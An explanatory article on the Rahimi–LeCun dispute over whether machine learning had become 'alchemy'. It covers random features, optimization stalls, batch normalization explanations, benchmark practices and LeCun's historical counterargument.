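# The Rahimi–LeCun dispute over machine learning as alchemy

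## The 2017 award talk and the work it honoured

The Rahimi–LeCun dispute is a disagreement among machine learning researchers over how well a field should understand the methods it relies on. It began on 5 December 2017 in Long Beach, California, at NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS), one of the field's largest conferences. According to the NeurIPS schedule, the winners of the "test of time" award, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had twenty minutes that morning. Rahimi spoke for both, and said that machine learning had become alchemy because its methods worked but nobody could say why. The next day Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, objected in a Facebook post, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.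 Rahimi answered about six hours later, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), with a short and conciliatory *Response to Yann LeCun*. On 11 December Rahimi and Recht published *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which corrected and clarified parts of the talk.

NeurIPS's *Test of Time Award* (2018) describes the award as going to a paper from about ten years earlier that has had "a significant impact" on the research community. According to NeurIPS's *opening remarks* (2017), a committee chose the 2017 winner, a paper on "random features" that Rahimi and Recht had presented at the 2007 conference, when they worked at Intel and Caltech. Much of the talk is a story about that paper. The story depends on some mathematics and is the basis for Rahimi's complaint about the state of the field in 2017.

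### Training and generalization

Machine learning means fitting a function to examples. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple operations, with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a set of lecture notes, Letendre, Guymont and Mehdizadeh (2019), in *IFT 6085*, write a small network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The parameters in W₁ combine those numbers into new ones, the nonlinear function σ transforms each result (a common choice replaces negative values with zero), and W₂ takes a weighted sum of the transformed values to give the output. Deep learning uses networks with many such layers.

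Training sets the parameters. The researcher chooses a loss, which measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer (the squared difference, say), and averages it over the training examples. This average is the training error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∇E(w)

where w stands for all the parameters, E for the training error, ∇E for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the size of the step, or learning rate. The researcher has to set η before training starts, which makes it a hyperparameter. The number of layers is another.

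How low an error gradient descent reaches depends on the shape of E. A convex error surface is shaped like a bowl, so a point from which no small step leads downhill is at the lowest level. Neural networks have non-convex error surfaces, which can contain many separate valleys, so the end point may depend on the starting point. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) describes non-convex problems as typically hard both to solve and to analyze.

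The goal of training is generalization, which is how well a model performs on data outside its training set. A low training error doesn't guarantee this, because a model that has memorized every training example can still fail on everything else. Researchers estimate generalization by holding some examples back from training and measuring the model's error on them, called the test error. The difference between test error and training error is the generalization gap.

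### Random features

At the 2006 conference, deep learning was a novelty, and people speculated about whether it could compete with kernel machines, the best known of which is the support vector machine (SVM). This was hard to test because kernel machines were too slow to train on large datasets, so Rahimi and Recht set out to make training faster.

A kernel k(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and sinks towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with the n training examples:

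f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

Each example contributes in proportion to its similarity to x and to its weight αᵢ. Finding the weights is usually a convex problem, and with enough data a machine of this kind can approximate any function, but it is hard to train on large datasets. Kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, needs the similarity of every pair of examples. For n examples, that takes n² numbers in memory and, according to Rudi and Rosasco, roughly n³ operations. Half a million examples make 250 billion similarities, or two terabytes at eight bytes each. SVM programs could avoid storing the whole table, but Rahimi and Recht wrote in their 2007 paper, *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, that training on that many examples could still take days.

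Their remedy was to replace the kernel with a sum over D random functions:

k(x, x′) ≈ Σⱼ z(x; ωⱼ) z(x′; ωⱼ)

One choice of z that suits the Gaussian kernel is

z(x; ωⱼ) = √(2/D) cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where ωⱼ is a random vector from a normal distribution and bⱼ a random angle between 0 and 2π. Neither depends on the data.

This works because 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B) for any two angles. Put A = ω·x + b and B = ω·x′ + b. In A − B the random angle b cancels, which leaves cos(ω·(x − x′)). In A + B it appears twice, and since b is equally likely to be any angle, that term averages to zero. The average of cos(ω·(x − x′)) over all normally distributed vectors ω is the Gaussian kernel, and the sample average over D random draws estimates it. Bochner's theorem, a classical result in harmonic analysis, extends the method to every continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′, each with its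 own distribution for ω.

The saving appears when one puts the approximation into the kernel machine and swaps the order of the two sums:

f(x) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ z(xᵢ; ωⱼ) z(x; ωⱼ) = Σⱼ βⱼ z(x; ωⱼ), with βⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢ z(xᵢ; ωⱼ)

The n weights α have been reduced to D weights β. Instead of computing α, one evaluates D random cosines on each example and fits β by linear regression. With 32,000 examples and 500 cosines, the table in memory shrinks from about a billion numbers to 16 million. In a classroom demonstration from Carnegie Mellon's *Random Feature Machines, a.k.a. Random Kitchen Sinks* (2021), 30 random cosines are enough to sort 200 points into their two classes without a mistake. Those same points were used for fitting, so the result doesn't measure generalization.

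The result is also a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the inner parameters stay at their random starting values and only the outer weights are trained. Salanevich and Schavemaker (2023) point out in *Efficient uniform approximation using Random Vector Functional Link networks* that this restriction makes training a linear problem and avoids the difficulties of non-convex loss surfaces. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces fixed random weights back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, and the bibliography *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) lists a 1994 paper by Pao, Park and Sobajic as "at the least a highly similar idea". (LeCun made a jibe in his post about "1957-style random feature methods".) The new element in 2007 was the link with kernels, which gave a method for choosing the random distribution and a bound on the approximation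 error.

### A few hundred functions

Rahimi and Recht compared the method with exact SVMs. The error below for the two regression tasks, CPU and Census, is the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the true values. The error for the two classification tasks is the share of wrong answers on test data.

| Dataset | Training examples | Random cosines (D) | Error, random cosines | Error, exact SVM | Time, random cosines | Time, exact SVM |
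|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 6,500 | 300 | 3.6% | 11% | 20 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Census | 18,000 | 500 | 5% | 9% | 36 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Adult | 32,000 | 500 | 14.9% | 15.1% | 9 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Forest Cover | 522,000 | 5,000 | 11.6% | 2.2% | 71 minutes | 44 hours |

On the Forest Cover dataset, the cosines did badly even when 5,000 were used. Another kind of random function places a random grid over the inputs and records which cell each input falls into. It matched the exact machine's 2.2% error rate in 25 minutes. Rahimi and Recht's explanation was that cosines suit smooth interpolation, while grids suit tasks that require memorizing local detail.

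They also ran a fifth dataset, a log of network traffic with 4.9 million examples, but discounted it because it is so repetitive that 50 random examples are enough to reach an error of about 8%. On the same data they reproduced the 6.2% error of a rival method, the Core Vector Machine, but the error rose to 18% when they shuffled the training examples.

The method was supposed to work because it imitated a kernel machine, yet in the first three rows of the table a rough imitation had lower test errors than the original. Rahimi made much of this puzzle ten years later. The imitation is rough because an average of D random draws has a variance that falls as 1/D, so its typical error falls only as 1/√D. Getting the kernel right to within 1% takes about 10,000 random functions, while with 300 to 500 cosines the typical error is around 5%. For a single pair of inputs, the 2007 paper bounds the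 probability of an error of ε or larger by 2 exp(−Dε²/2), and pushing that bound below 5% at ε = 0.01 takes some 74,000 functions. *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features* cites a result from probability theory that 1/√D is the best possible rate.

Some of that advantage may come from the fitting method. Ridge regression directly minimizes squared error, which determines the score on CPU and Census, while SVMs minimize a different quantity. The Core Vector Machine, also an approximate method, halved the exact SVM's error on CPU too. Rahimi and Recht did not run exact ridge regression with the same kernel, which would have separated the effect of the random functions from that of the fitting method. On Adult the two errors are practically equal, which still needs explaining because the approximation is so coarse.

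### The rigor police

In the talk, Rahimi recalled that NIPS in those years had what he called the "rigor police", people who came to posters and asked hard questions. He and Recht were afraid of what they would ask about this one. (The addendum names four of them by first name, Nati, Shai, Ofer and Manfred, and explains that the phrase was a metaphor for an inner voice that holds one's own arguments to a higher standard.) Rahimi and Recht's method worked, but their explanation did not account for how well. In 2008 they published two more papers in search of a better explanation.

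*Uniform Approximation of Functions with Random Bases* concerns how closely a weighted sum of random functions can match a target function directly. The other, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, deals with test error and leaves kernels out of the argument. Take any family of simple bounded functions: cosines, or threshold rules that only check whether one input exceeds some value. Draw D of them at random, leave them as they are, and fit the weights by convex optimization. Rahimi and Recht proved that, with high probability,

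true error of the fitted function − lowest true error in the class ≤ constant × (1/√n + 1/√D)

The true error is the expected loss on new data from the same source. The class consists of all weighted combinations, including infinite ones, that give no function a weight far out of proportion to its chance of being drawn. The 1/√n term comes from judging by n training examples instead of all possible data, and the 1/√D term comes from using only D functions.

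The proof of the second term starts from the best function in the class. It multiplies each of the D random functions by its weight in that best function, divided by its probability of being drawn. The average of the results equals the best function in expectation and typically differs from it by about 1/√D. So a good set of weights exists, and the fitting step, which minimizes the training error, finds one that is nearly as good or better.

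Individual similarities can then be off by 5% without harm, as long as some weighting of the cosines predicts well. And since the fitted weights no longer have to match those of a kernel machine, it is no longer paradoxical for the method to have a lower test error than the kernel machine. In experiments with random threshold rules on three datasets, the method came close to the accuracy of AdaBoost, which picks such rules carefully one at a time. It needed more rules but was ten to a thousand times faster.

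The theorem does not, however, yield the number 500. To keep the 1/√D term as small as the 1/√n term, D has to be about as large as n, so for the 32,000 examples of Adult the bound requires about 32,000 functions, up to constants. Rudi and Rosasco pointed out in 2016 that the result, taken at face value, implied that any saving in computation had to reduce accuracy. They proved that for ridge regression about √n log n random functions are enough to match the error guarantee of the exact kernel method. For 32,000 examples that is roughly 1,900 before constants, much closer to the number that had worked in 2007. They again measured error against the best function that the kernel allows, so their sharper result came partly from returning to kernels.

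Rahimi presented the episode as an example of how research should be done. The method had worked better than its original justification could explain, and he and Recht, expecting hard questions, kept working until they had a justification that fitted. It was still loose, and other researchers tightened it eight years later. That hardly weakens the example, but it does show how long a full explanation can take, even for a method that needs only a few lines of code.

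He then compared 2007 with 2017 and granted that much had improved. Researchers now shared their code and measured their methods on common benchmarks, whereas he and Recht had once had to rerun rival teams' compiled programs to get a comparison. Synced reported that he also credited the field with impressive products: machines that could beat people at Go, identify objects in pictures and recognize speech. But he thought researchers had lost some of the habit of asking why a method works and persisting until somebody has an answer.

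## Rahimi and Recht's case: explain methods with simple experiments

Rahimi called research that has lost this habit "alchemy", and he meant it only partly as a criticism. Alchemists invented metallurgy, textile dyes, ways of making medicine and the processes behind modern glass. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes him as saying "Alchemy worked." But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases, and later scientists had to abandon most of alchemy's theories.

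Good glass is evidence that the glassmaker's recipe works, but hardly evidence for the glassmaker's theory of matter. Similarly, a high benchmark score is a reason to trust a system, but only a weak reason to trust its designers' explanation of why it works. Researchers who accept the explanation because of the score may build the next system on a false idea.

Rahimi also said that alchemy is fine for photo-sharing services, but that the field was now building systems "that govern health care and our participation in civil debate", and he wanted those to rest on verifiable knowledge. This doesn't by itself show that methods need explaining, because people can verify that something works without understanding it, as doctors do with some drugs. But a test covers only the conditions in which someone ran it. To judge whether a diagnostic system will also work at another hospital, with different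 scanners and patients, one needs some idea of what its accuracy depends on.

Practitioners also lose time when a network fails to train, because the cause may be the data, the design, the learning rate or a bug, and often nobody can tell which. Newcomers suffer most, and Rahimi called the problem "one of pedagogy" in the reply to LeCun. "Many of us feel like we're operating on an alien technology," he told the journalist Matthew Hutson of *Science*. In *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy*, Hutson (2018) also reports that Rahimi distinguished a single system that is a black box from "an entire field that's become a black box". François Chollet, another Google researcher, complained to Hutson that people adopt pet methods for tuning learning rates without understanding why one is better than another.

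### A network that almost stops learning

Rahimi's evidence for this last claim included a small experiment with gradient descent. He took a network with two layers and no nonlinear function, and trained it to imitate a fixed matrix A:

min E‖W₁W₂x − Ax‖²

Here E is the average over inputs x. Any W₁ and W₂ whose product is A are a correct solution. Rahimi chose an A with a condition number of 10²⁰, so it stretches some directions 10²⁰ times as much as others. Gradient descent reduced the error quickly and then almost stalled, although it had not reached a local minimum. An older algorithm, the Levenberg–Marquardt method, kept making progress.

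A simplified case with two parameters shows how such a stall can happen. Let the error be

½(u² + 0.00001v²)

The surface is a long, narrow valley, with curvature 1 across it and curvature 10⁻⁵ along it. For a bowl-shaped surface like this one, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the distance from the minimum after t steps of size η, in a direction with curvature a, as

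(1 − ηa)ᵗ × starting distance

With step size 1, the first step brings u exactly to zero, but each step only multiplies v by 0.99999, so halving v takes about 69,000 steps. A bigger step size hardly helps. Above η = 2, u overshoots zero by more each time and diverges, and even at η = 2, halving v still takes about 35,000 steps.

Roughly speaking, the Levenberg–Marquardt method divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction plus a small constant. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, one step cuts v to an eleventh of its value. Each step requires solving a system of equations with one unknown for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of coefficients has 10¹² entries.

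Unlike the curvature of this valley, a real network's curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with extremely small steps and saw its largest curvature rise from 6.3 to more than 2,200. With ordinary step sizes, the curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value. The training error rose and fell in the short term but decreased over longer periods, whereas the formula above predicts divergence once the curvature passes 2/η. The simplified case explains slow progress in flat directions, but not why training remains stable enough to work.

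Within a week, Rahimi and Recht had corrected or qualified much of this part of the talk. A colleague had pointed out that 10²⁰ seemed high. (Standard double-precision arithmetic resolves only about sixteen digits, so rounding errors might have contributed to the stall.) According to *An Addendum to Alchemy*, the network behaved similarly at 10⁵.

Another correction concerned a colleague named Boris, whose training had broken down after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The talk had presented this as an example of how fragile gradient descent is, but Rahimi and Recht accepted that it was an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded a setting of Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from 0.999 to 1. Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes, and the setting is the weight on the old average. At 1, the average stays at its initial value of zero,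 and the program divides by zero. Rahimi and Recht stood by two other cases, in which adding up the same numbers in a different order had led gradient descent to very different solutions.

The addendum also made it harder to draw a practical lesson from the comparison with Levenberg–Marquardt. Practitioners adjust their models until gradient descent or a similar method can train them, so the models in use suit those methods. An optimizer that reaches a lower training error sooner can therefore give a worse test error. This weakens the case for replacing gradient descent but strengthens the complaint that practitioners don't understand their methods, because nobody can study the training method and the model separately.

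Rahimi and Recht added that by rigor they had meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain complicated systems. They objected to empiricism that consists of beating benchmarks or trying things until they work. They denied wanting to slow down invention.

### Batch normalization

The talk's other main example was batch normalization, or batch norm, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. Networks usually train on small batches of examples, perhaps 128 at a time. For each number y that a layer computes, batch norm takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch and replaces y with

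γŷ + β, where ŷ = (y − μ)/σ

The scale γ and the shift β are trainable parameters. Networks with this step train faster, and by 2018 most deep learning models included it.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch norm speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift". When training changes the early layers of a network, the later layers receive different inputs, so each layer has to learn from data that keep changing. Batch norm reduces this shift, they said, by keeping the mean and variance of the inputs steady. Rahimi asked what exactly internal covariate shift was, whether anyone had shown that batch norm reduces it, and why reducing it should speed up training. He had also meant to say that batch norm works amazingly well, but left that out because of "stage panic", according to the addendum.

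Less than six months later, four researchers at MIT had tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2018). They cite the talk and thank Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft. They trained an image-recognition network with and without batch norm on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With batch norm, the network learned much faster and reached a test accuracy of 83%, compared with 80% without it.

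They then built a third version to undo the steadying effect. After each batch norm layer they added random noise to every output, and changed the mean and spread of the noise at every training step. The layers' inputs shifted even more than in the network without batch norm. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch norm, and much better than the one without. If steady inputs were the source of the benefit, the noise should have removed most of it. The same amount of noise prevented the network without batch norm from training at all.

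Random noise may differ from the shift that Ioffe and Szegedy had in mind, which comes from the network's own updates, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured that shift directly. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients indicates how much the layer's task has changed. It was about as large with batch norm as without, and often larger. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer linear network, similar to Rahimi's example but deeper. There, the gradients barely changed without batch norm and were almost unrelated with it, yet the network trained far better with batch norm.

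Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch norm helps by making the error surface smoother. They moved the parameters in the direction of the gradient and measured how much the gradient changed. Early in training, it changed almost a hundred times less with batch norm. If the gradient changes little, the algorithm can take a large step without ending up somewhere unexpected.

They supported this with a theorem about a single layer. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs on the m examples of a batch, and ĝ the same gradient after batch norm is in place. Then

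‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨ŷ, g⟩²/m)

The subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would move all m outputs by the same amount or scale them all by the same factor. Batch norm cancels both kinds of change, so neither can affect the loss. The bound guarantees a smaller gradient only if γ is not much larger than σ, and Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

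The experiments against the old explanation have held up better than the new explanation. Cohen and colleagues found no evidence that batch norm makes the surface smoother along the path training takes. However, they computed each step from the whole training set, while Santurkar and colleagues used small batches. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes a side result of the 2018 work, that batch norm gives training a better starting point. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers a rival explanation, that batch norm helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each on its own.

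Some researchers still defend the internal covariate shift explanation. *An Internal Covariate Shift Bounding Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that batch norm can limit the shift in low dimensions and with little noise. But it also points out that the shift vanishes when the gradients do, and a network without gradients learns nothing, so a small shift can't fully explain good training.

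More recent work on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, supports the same conclusion. Transformers generally use a method similar to batch norm that averages within one example instead of across a batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces that step with γ tanh(αx) + β, an S-shaped curve that squeezes extreme values and computes no averages. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses a similar curve and reports better results than normalization gives on images, speech and DNA sequences. At least in these networks, good results don't require holding the mean and variance of the inputs steady.

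Rahimi was right that the field had accepted an explanation without testing it. Some teachers still accept it. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an introduction from November 2026, presents internal covariate shift as the problem that batch norm solves. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the covariate shift and smoothing explanations complementary, and says the smoothing one is easier to test.

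### Weak comparisons

In April 2018 Rahimi and three colleagues, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko, presented a paper called "Winner's Curse?" at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The title comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Something similar can happen when researchers tune hyperparameters. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies from setting to setting with a standard deviation of one point. If a team tries 100 settings of its own method and five of the older one, and reports the best of each, its own method will look about 1.3 points better on average.

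According to Hutson, one example in the paper is a leading translation system. It translated from English into German and French better and more efficiently after other researchers removed most of its complexity, so its designers had not known which parts mattered. Ferenc Huszár of Twitter described the reverse case to Hutson, saying that sometimes an algorithm's central idea is flawed and all of the improvement comes from tricks added on top.

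An ablation can expose both problems because it involves removing one part at a time and measuring what changes. The paper also recommended "sliced analysis", which breaks a result down by type of case. For instance, a translation system with a better average score may have become worse on long sentences. Another recommendation was to try many settings and report all the results, which would reveal unequal tuning. These remedies take computing time and bring little reward. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind told Hutson that a paper is more likely to be published if it beats a benchmark than if it explains how an algorithm works.

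Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt extended the criticism to the way researchers write. Their *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes papers that present speculation as explanation, credit a new design for gains that came from tuning, use mathematics to impress rather than clarify, or apply suggestive words such as "understanding" to technical results. Internal covariate shift was one of their examples. Lipton and Steinhardt said their own earlier work had some of the same faults, and acknowledged that standards in areas such as reproducibility were much higher than a decade before.

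For *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from graphs (data about connected items such as molecules or web pages). In one sign of progress, fewer papers now use one of the old collections of test datasets. But use of another old group, whose known flaws include leaked test data, has grown. In 2025 it appeared in 42.4% of the papers that used any of five common benchmark groups. Of all the papers, 67.1% contain at least one result for which another paper had already published a significantly better figure with the same method. Such outdated figures make a new method look stronger than it is. In 38.5% of the cases, using the better figure would have closed at least half of the gap to the best known result.

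The 67.1% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a paper with twenty comparisons counts even if only one is flawed. The share of individual results with this flaw is lower, reaching 29.6% on the worst dataset. Automatic extraction may also have matched experiments that weren't comparable. Since the figure pools all years, it can't show whether the problem has shrunk. The problem was less common on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public ranking, where authors can easily look up the best earlier results.

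Comparisons of optimizers have had similar results. Slides from a 2026 ICML Tutorial list a 2020 benchmark in which newer methods consistently failed to beat Adam, and a 2025 study in which the speedups from newer methods were smaller than their inventors had claimed and shrank further as models grew. "Winner's Curse?" had called for controlled comparisons like these, and the results suggest that many of the original papers lacked them.

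Recht's view of theory has changed. In 2017 he and Rahimi wanted "simple theorems" as well as simple experiments, and in 2018 Recht told Hutson that AI should learn from physicists, who use toy versions of a problem to find out what causes a phenomenon. The 2026 slides quote him saying more bluntly, "I'm skeptical that optimization theory helps us do anything". In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) also remarks that practitioners, not statisticians, invented the routine of training on one set of data and testing on another, which is a point in LeCun's favour.

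Recht's views on enforcement and benchmarks have changed less. The "rigor police" of 2017 were meant to be an inner voice, and in 2025 the only requirement he would impose on other researchers was more openness about code, data and models. He still doubts that benchmarks can settle what matters most. In a later post on generative AI, he argues that no leaderboard will determine its worth and that people will judge it by what they are willing to pay for.

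## LeCun's case: working methods usually come before their theory

LeCun agreed with Rahimi that the field should understand its methods better. But he considered inventing new methods a goal in its own right, and wrote that in the history of science and technology the invention has "almost always" come before the theory. The lens and the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on complicated ones only once they matter in practice. On this view, nobody would develop a theory of neural networks until they were useful.

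LeCun warned that a field that insists on theory will choose methods because they are easy to analyse, even if others work better. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He said machine learning had already made this mistake when it abandoned neural networks for more than ten years. Training them was not guaranteed to converge because their loss functions were non-convex, so researchers turned to convex methods that had this guarantee. He argued that calling a successful community alchemists could encourage the same attitude. Anyone unhappy with the state of understanding, in his view, should "fix it", as he had tried to do by organizing workshops that brought mathematicians and deep learning researchers together.

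Rahimi's own experience with random features fits LeCun's claim that working methods usually come before their theory. The method worked in 2007, and a better explanation came a year later. So the two men agreed that a method may come before its theory, but disagreed about what researchers should do in the meantime.

### Five inventions

LeCun's historical claim depends heavily on which theory one pairs with each invention.

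| Invention | Theory that came later | Relevant theory that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Kepler's theory of lenses, 1611; law of refraction, published 1637 | Ibn al-Haytham's *Book of Optics*, 11th century |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824; laws of thermodynamics, around 1850 | Work on air pressure and the vacuum, from the 1640s |
| Aeroplane, 1903 | Joukowski's theorem on lift, 1906; Prandtl's wing theory, 1918 | Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, 1822–1845 |
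| Radio, 1890s | Shannon's information theory, 1948 | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, 1865 |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Computer science as a university subject, 1960s | Turing's theory of computation, 1936 |

The steam engine supports LeCun best. Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot asked how much work a given amount of heat can produce. In modern terms, his answer was that no engine can turn more than

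1 − T_cold / T_hot

of its heat into work, where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C the limit is about 19%. Nobody needed this formula to build an engine, though it later showed engineers why hotter steam was worth the trouble. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) takes LeCun's side with the same example and adds ships, which people improved by experience for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid flow.

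Radio is evidence against LeCun's general claim, because the theory that led to it came thirty years earlier. Maxwell's theory implied that electromagnetic waves exist, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s to test it, and Guglielmo Marconi then used them to send messages. LeCun's sentence is still literally true, because he named information theory, which engineers use to calculate how much data a noisy channel can carry.

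The computer is a similar case. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) traces the idea of a general-purpose computer to Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace in the 19th century. It credits the formal description to Alan Turing, who published it about nine years before engineers finished ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers. LeCun later softened two of his examples. The abstract of his 2019 talk, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), describes computer science as following the "programmable calculator" and aerodynamics as "largely" following the aeroplane.

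The aeroplane did come before a usable theory of wings. The Navier–Stokes equations already existed, but nobody could solve them for a wing. However, the Wright brothers did not simply try things until one of them flew. They calculated lift with the formula

L = k S V² C

where S is the wing area, V the airspeed, C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for air. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected. They checked the constant against their own glider measurements and found a value near 0.0033, whereas the usual figure was 0.005, which overestimates lift by half. Then they built a small wind tunnel, compared model wings of many shapes, and used the results to design the glider of 1902, which flew well.

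James Watt worked in a similar way. In the winter of 1763–64 he was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine that ran out of steam after a few strokes. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used enough to fill the cylinder several times. The engine sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam, so the next charge of steam had to heat the metal again. Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel and keeping the cylinder hot.

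LeCun wrote that criticizing deep learning researchers for their lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". But Watt had used measurements to isolate a cause, and the Wright brothers had tested a formula that others accepted without checking. They did what Rahimi was asking machine learning researchers to do, even though they had no finished theory.

Five chosen examples also can't establish that working methods "almost always" come before their theory. Quanta Magazine gives the counterexample of satellite navigation, which would drift by about seven miles a day without corrections from Einstein's general relativity. Nguyen starts from the opposite generalization, that reliable technology in the traditional sciences typically comes from theoretical understanding. The examples do show that inventors needn't wait for a theory, which is enough to support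 LeCun's warning, but they give no reason to skip the experiments.

### Why researchers abandoned neural networks

The neglect is well documented. *The big deal about neural networks* (2016) quotes statisticians who write that newer inventions sidelined neural networks in the mid-1990s, and that they came back "with a vengeance" after 2010. LeCun was also right that there was evidence for neural networks, since a system based on his was reading cheques in cash machines by 1994.

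It is less clear that the lack of guarantees was the main reason researchers gave up on neural networks. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun says he was too close to events to judge them without bias, but he offers some guesses, most of them practical. People had to write their own training programs in languages such as Fortran or C. They chose bad starting values for the parameters and often had nothing to train on except XOR, a toy problem with four examples. Training failed about half the time, and many gave up. LeCun's group had developed good software, but its employer, AT&T, would not have let it release the code.

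Theory plays a part in this account because textbooks recommended having fewer parameters than training examples, which led people to make their networks too small. Textbooks also warned readers away from non-convex problems. This supports LeCun, since advice drawn from simpler models discouraged people from using a method that worked. But it also illustrates Rahimi's complaint, because people followed a rule without checking whether it applied. An experiment that varied only the size of the network could have exposed the mistake, at least where there was enough data.

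According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, blames other obstacles: the datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and researchers used the wrong nonlinear function. In 2012 Hinton entered a deep network in the ImageNet image-recognition competition and got an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Neural networks soon took over the field, although nobody had yet proved that their training converges. This suggests that the missing guarantee had not been the main obstacle.

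Some rivals to neural networks were attractive for reasons other than theoretical guarantees. Random forests, which average the predictions of many partly random decision trees, became popular in the 2000s because they were easy to use and worked well on small datasets, even though their theory was thin.

LeCun could answer that the causes of the neglect aren't independent. If more people had believed in neural networks in 1998, they might have collected bigger datasets and written better software sooner. That is plausible, but faster computers came mostly from the chip industry and hardly depended on what machine learning researchers believed. The preference for provable methods probably prolonged the neglect, but small datasets and slow computers explain much of it.

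### Rahimi's reply and the early commentators

Rahimi did not dispute the history. "Alchemical approaches are important", he wrote, because they speed up work and fix immediate problems. A year earlier, a colleague, Moritz Hardt, had told him to fix whatever he disliked. Rahimi had found it hard to make progress with a small group, and the talk was "a plea for others to help". He suggested that LeCun was so good at building networks because he had run more experiments than almost anyone else. Newcomers lacked that experience, and they heard about whole models rather than "small building blocks". So Rahimi called the problem "one of pedagogy" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems.

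This and the addendum's definition of rigor as better experiments both answer the charge that Rahimi wanted theory first. It also partly answers LeCun's "fix it", because Rahimi had tried, and explaining what practitioners have learned requires their cooperation.

According to Synced, LeCun agreed with Rahimi about the teaching problem but answered that there may be no simple theorems specific to neural networks, just as there are no analytical solutions for the Navier–Stokes equations or the gravitational three-body problem. This is a serious objection to Rahimi's request for simple theorems, but not to his request for simple experiments. Engineers still test wings in wind tunnels, and astronomers still check predicted orbits against observations, without having those solutions.

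The reply also doesn't settle how much effort should go into explanation. LeCun told Hutson in 2018 that shifting too much effort away from new techniques could slow innovation, and that "engineering is messy". Reviewers could also turn a request for simple experiments into a requirement, whatever Rahimi intended.

Ferenc Huszár thought LeCun had argued partly against points Rahimi never made. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, he pictured machine learning as a graph, with methods as points and the connections between them as lines. Researchers could add a new point, find a connection that explained an existing method, or fill an obvious gap in a pattern. He thought the field celebrated new methods but rewarded explanations too little. In his view, researchers spent most of their time filling gaps because this was the safest way to produce papers.

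He also used LeCun's example against him, arguing that researchers were now unfairly dismissing ideas that didn't beat the best benchmark scores, just as they had once dismissed neural networks for lacking guarantees. He wrote that the original paper on generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two networks against each other, would be unpublishable by 2017 standards because its pictures weren't pretty enough.

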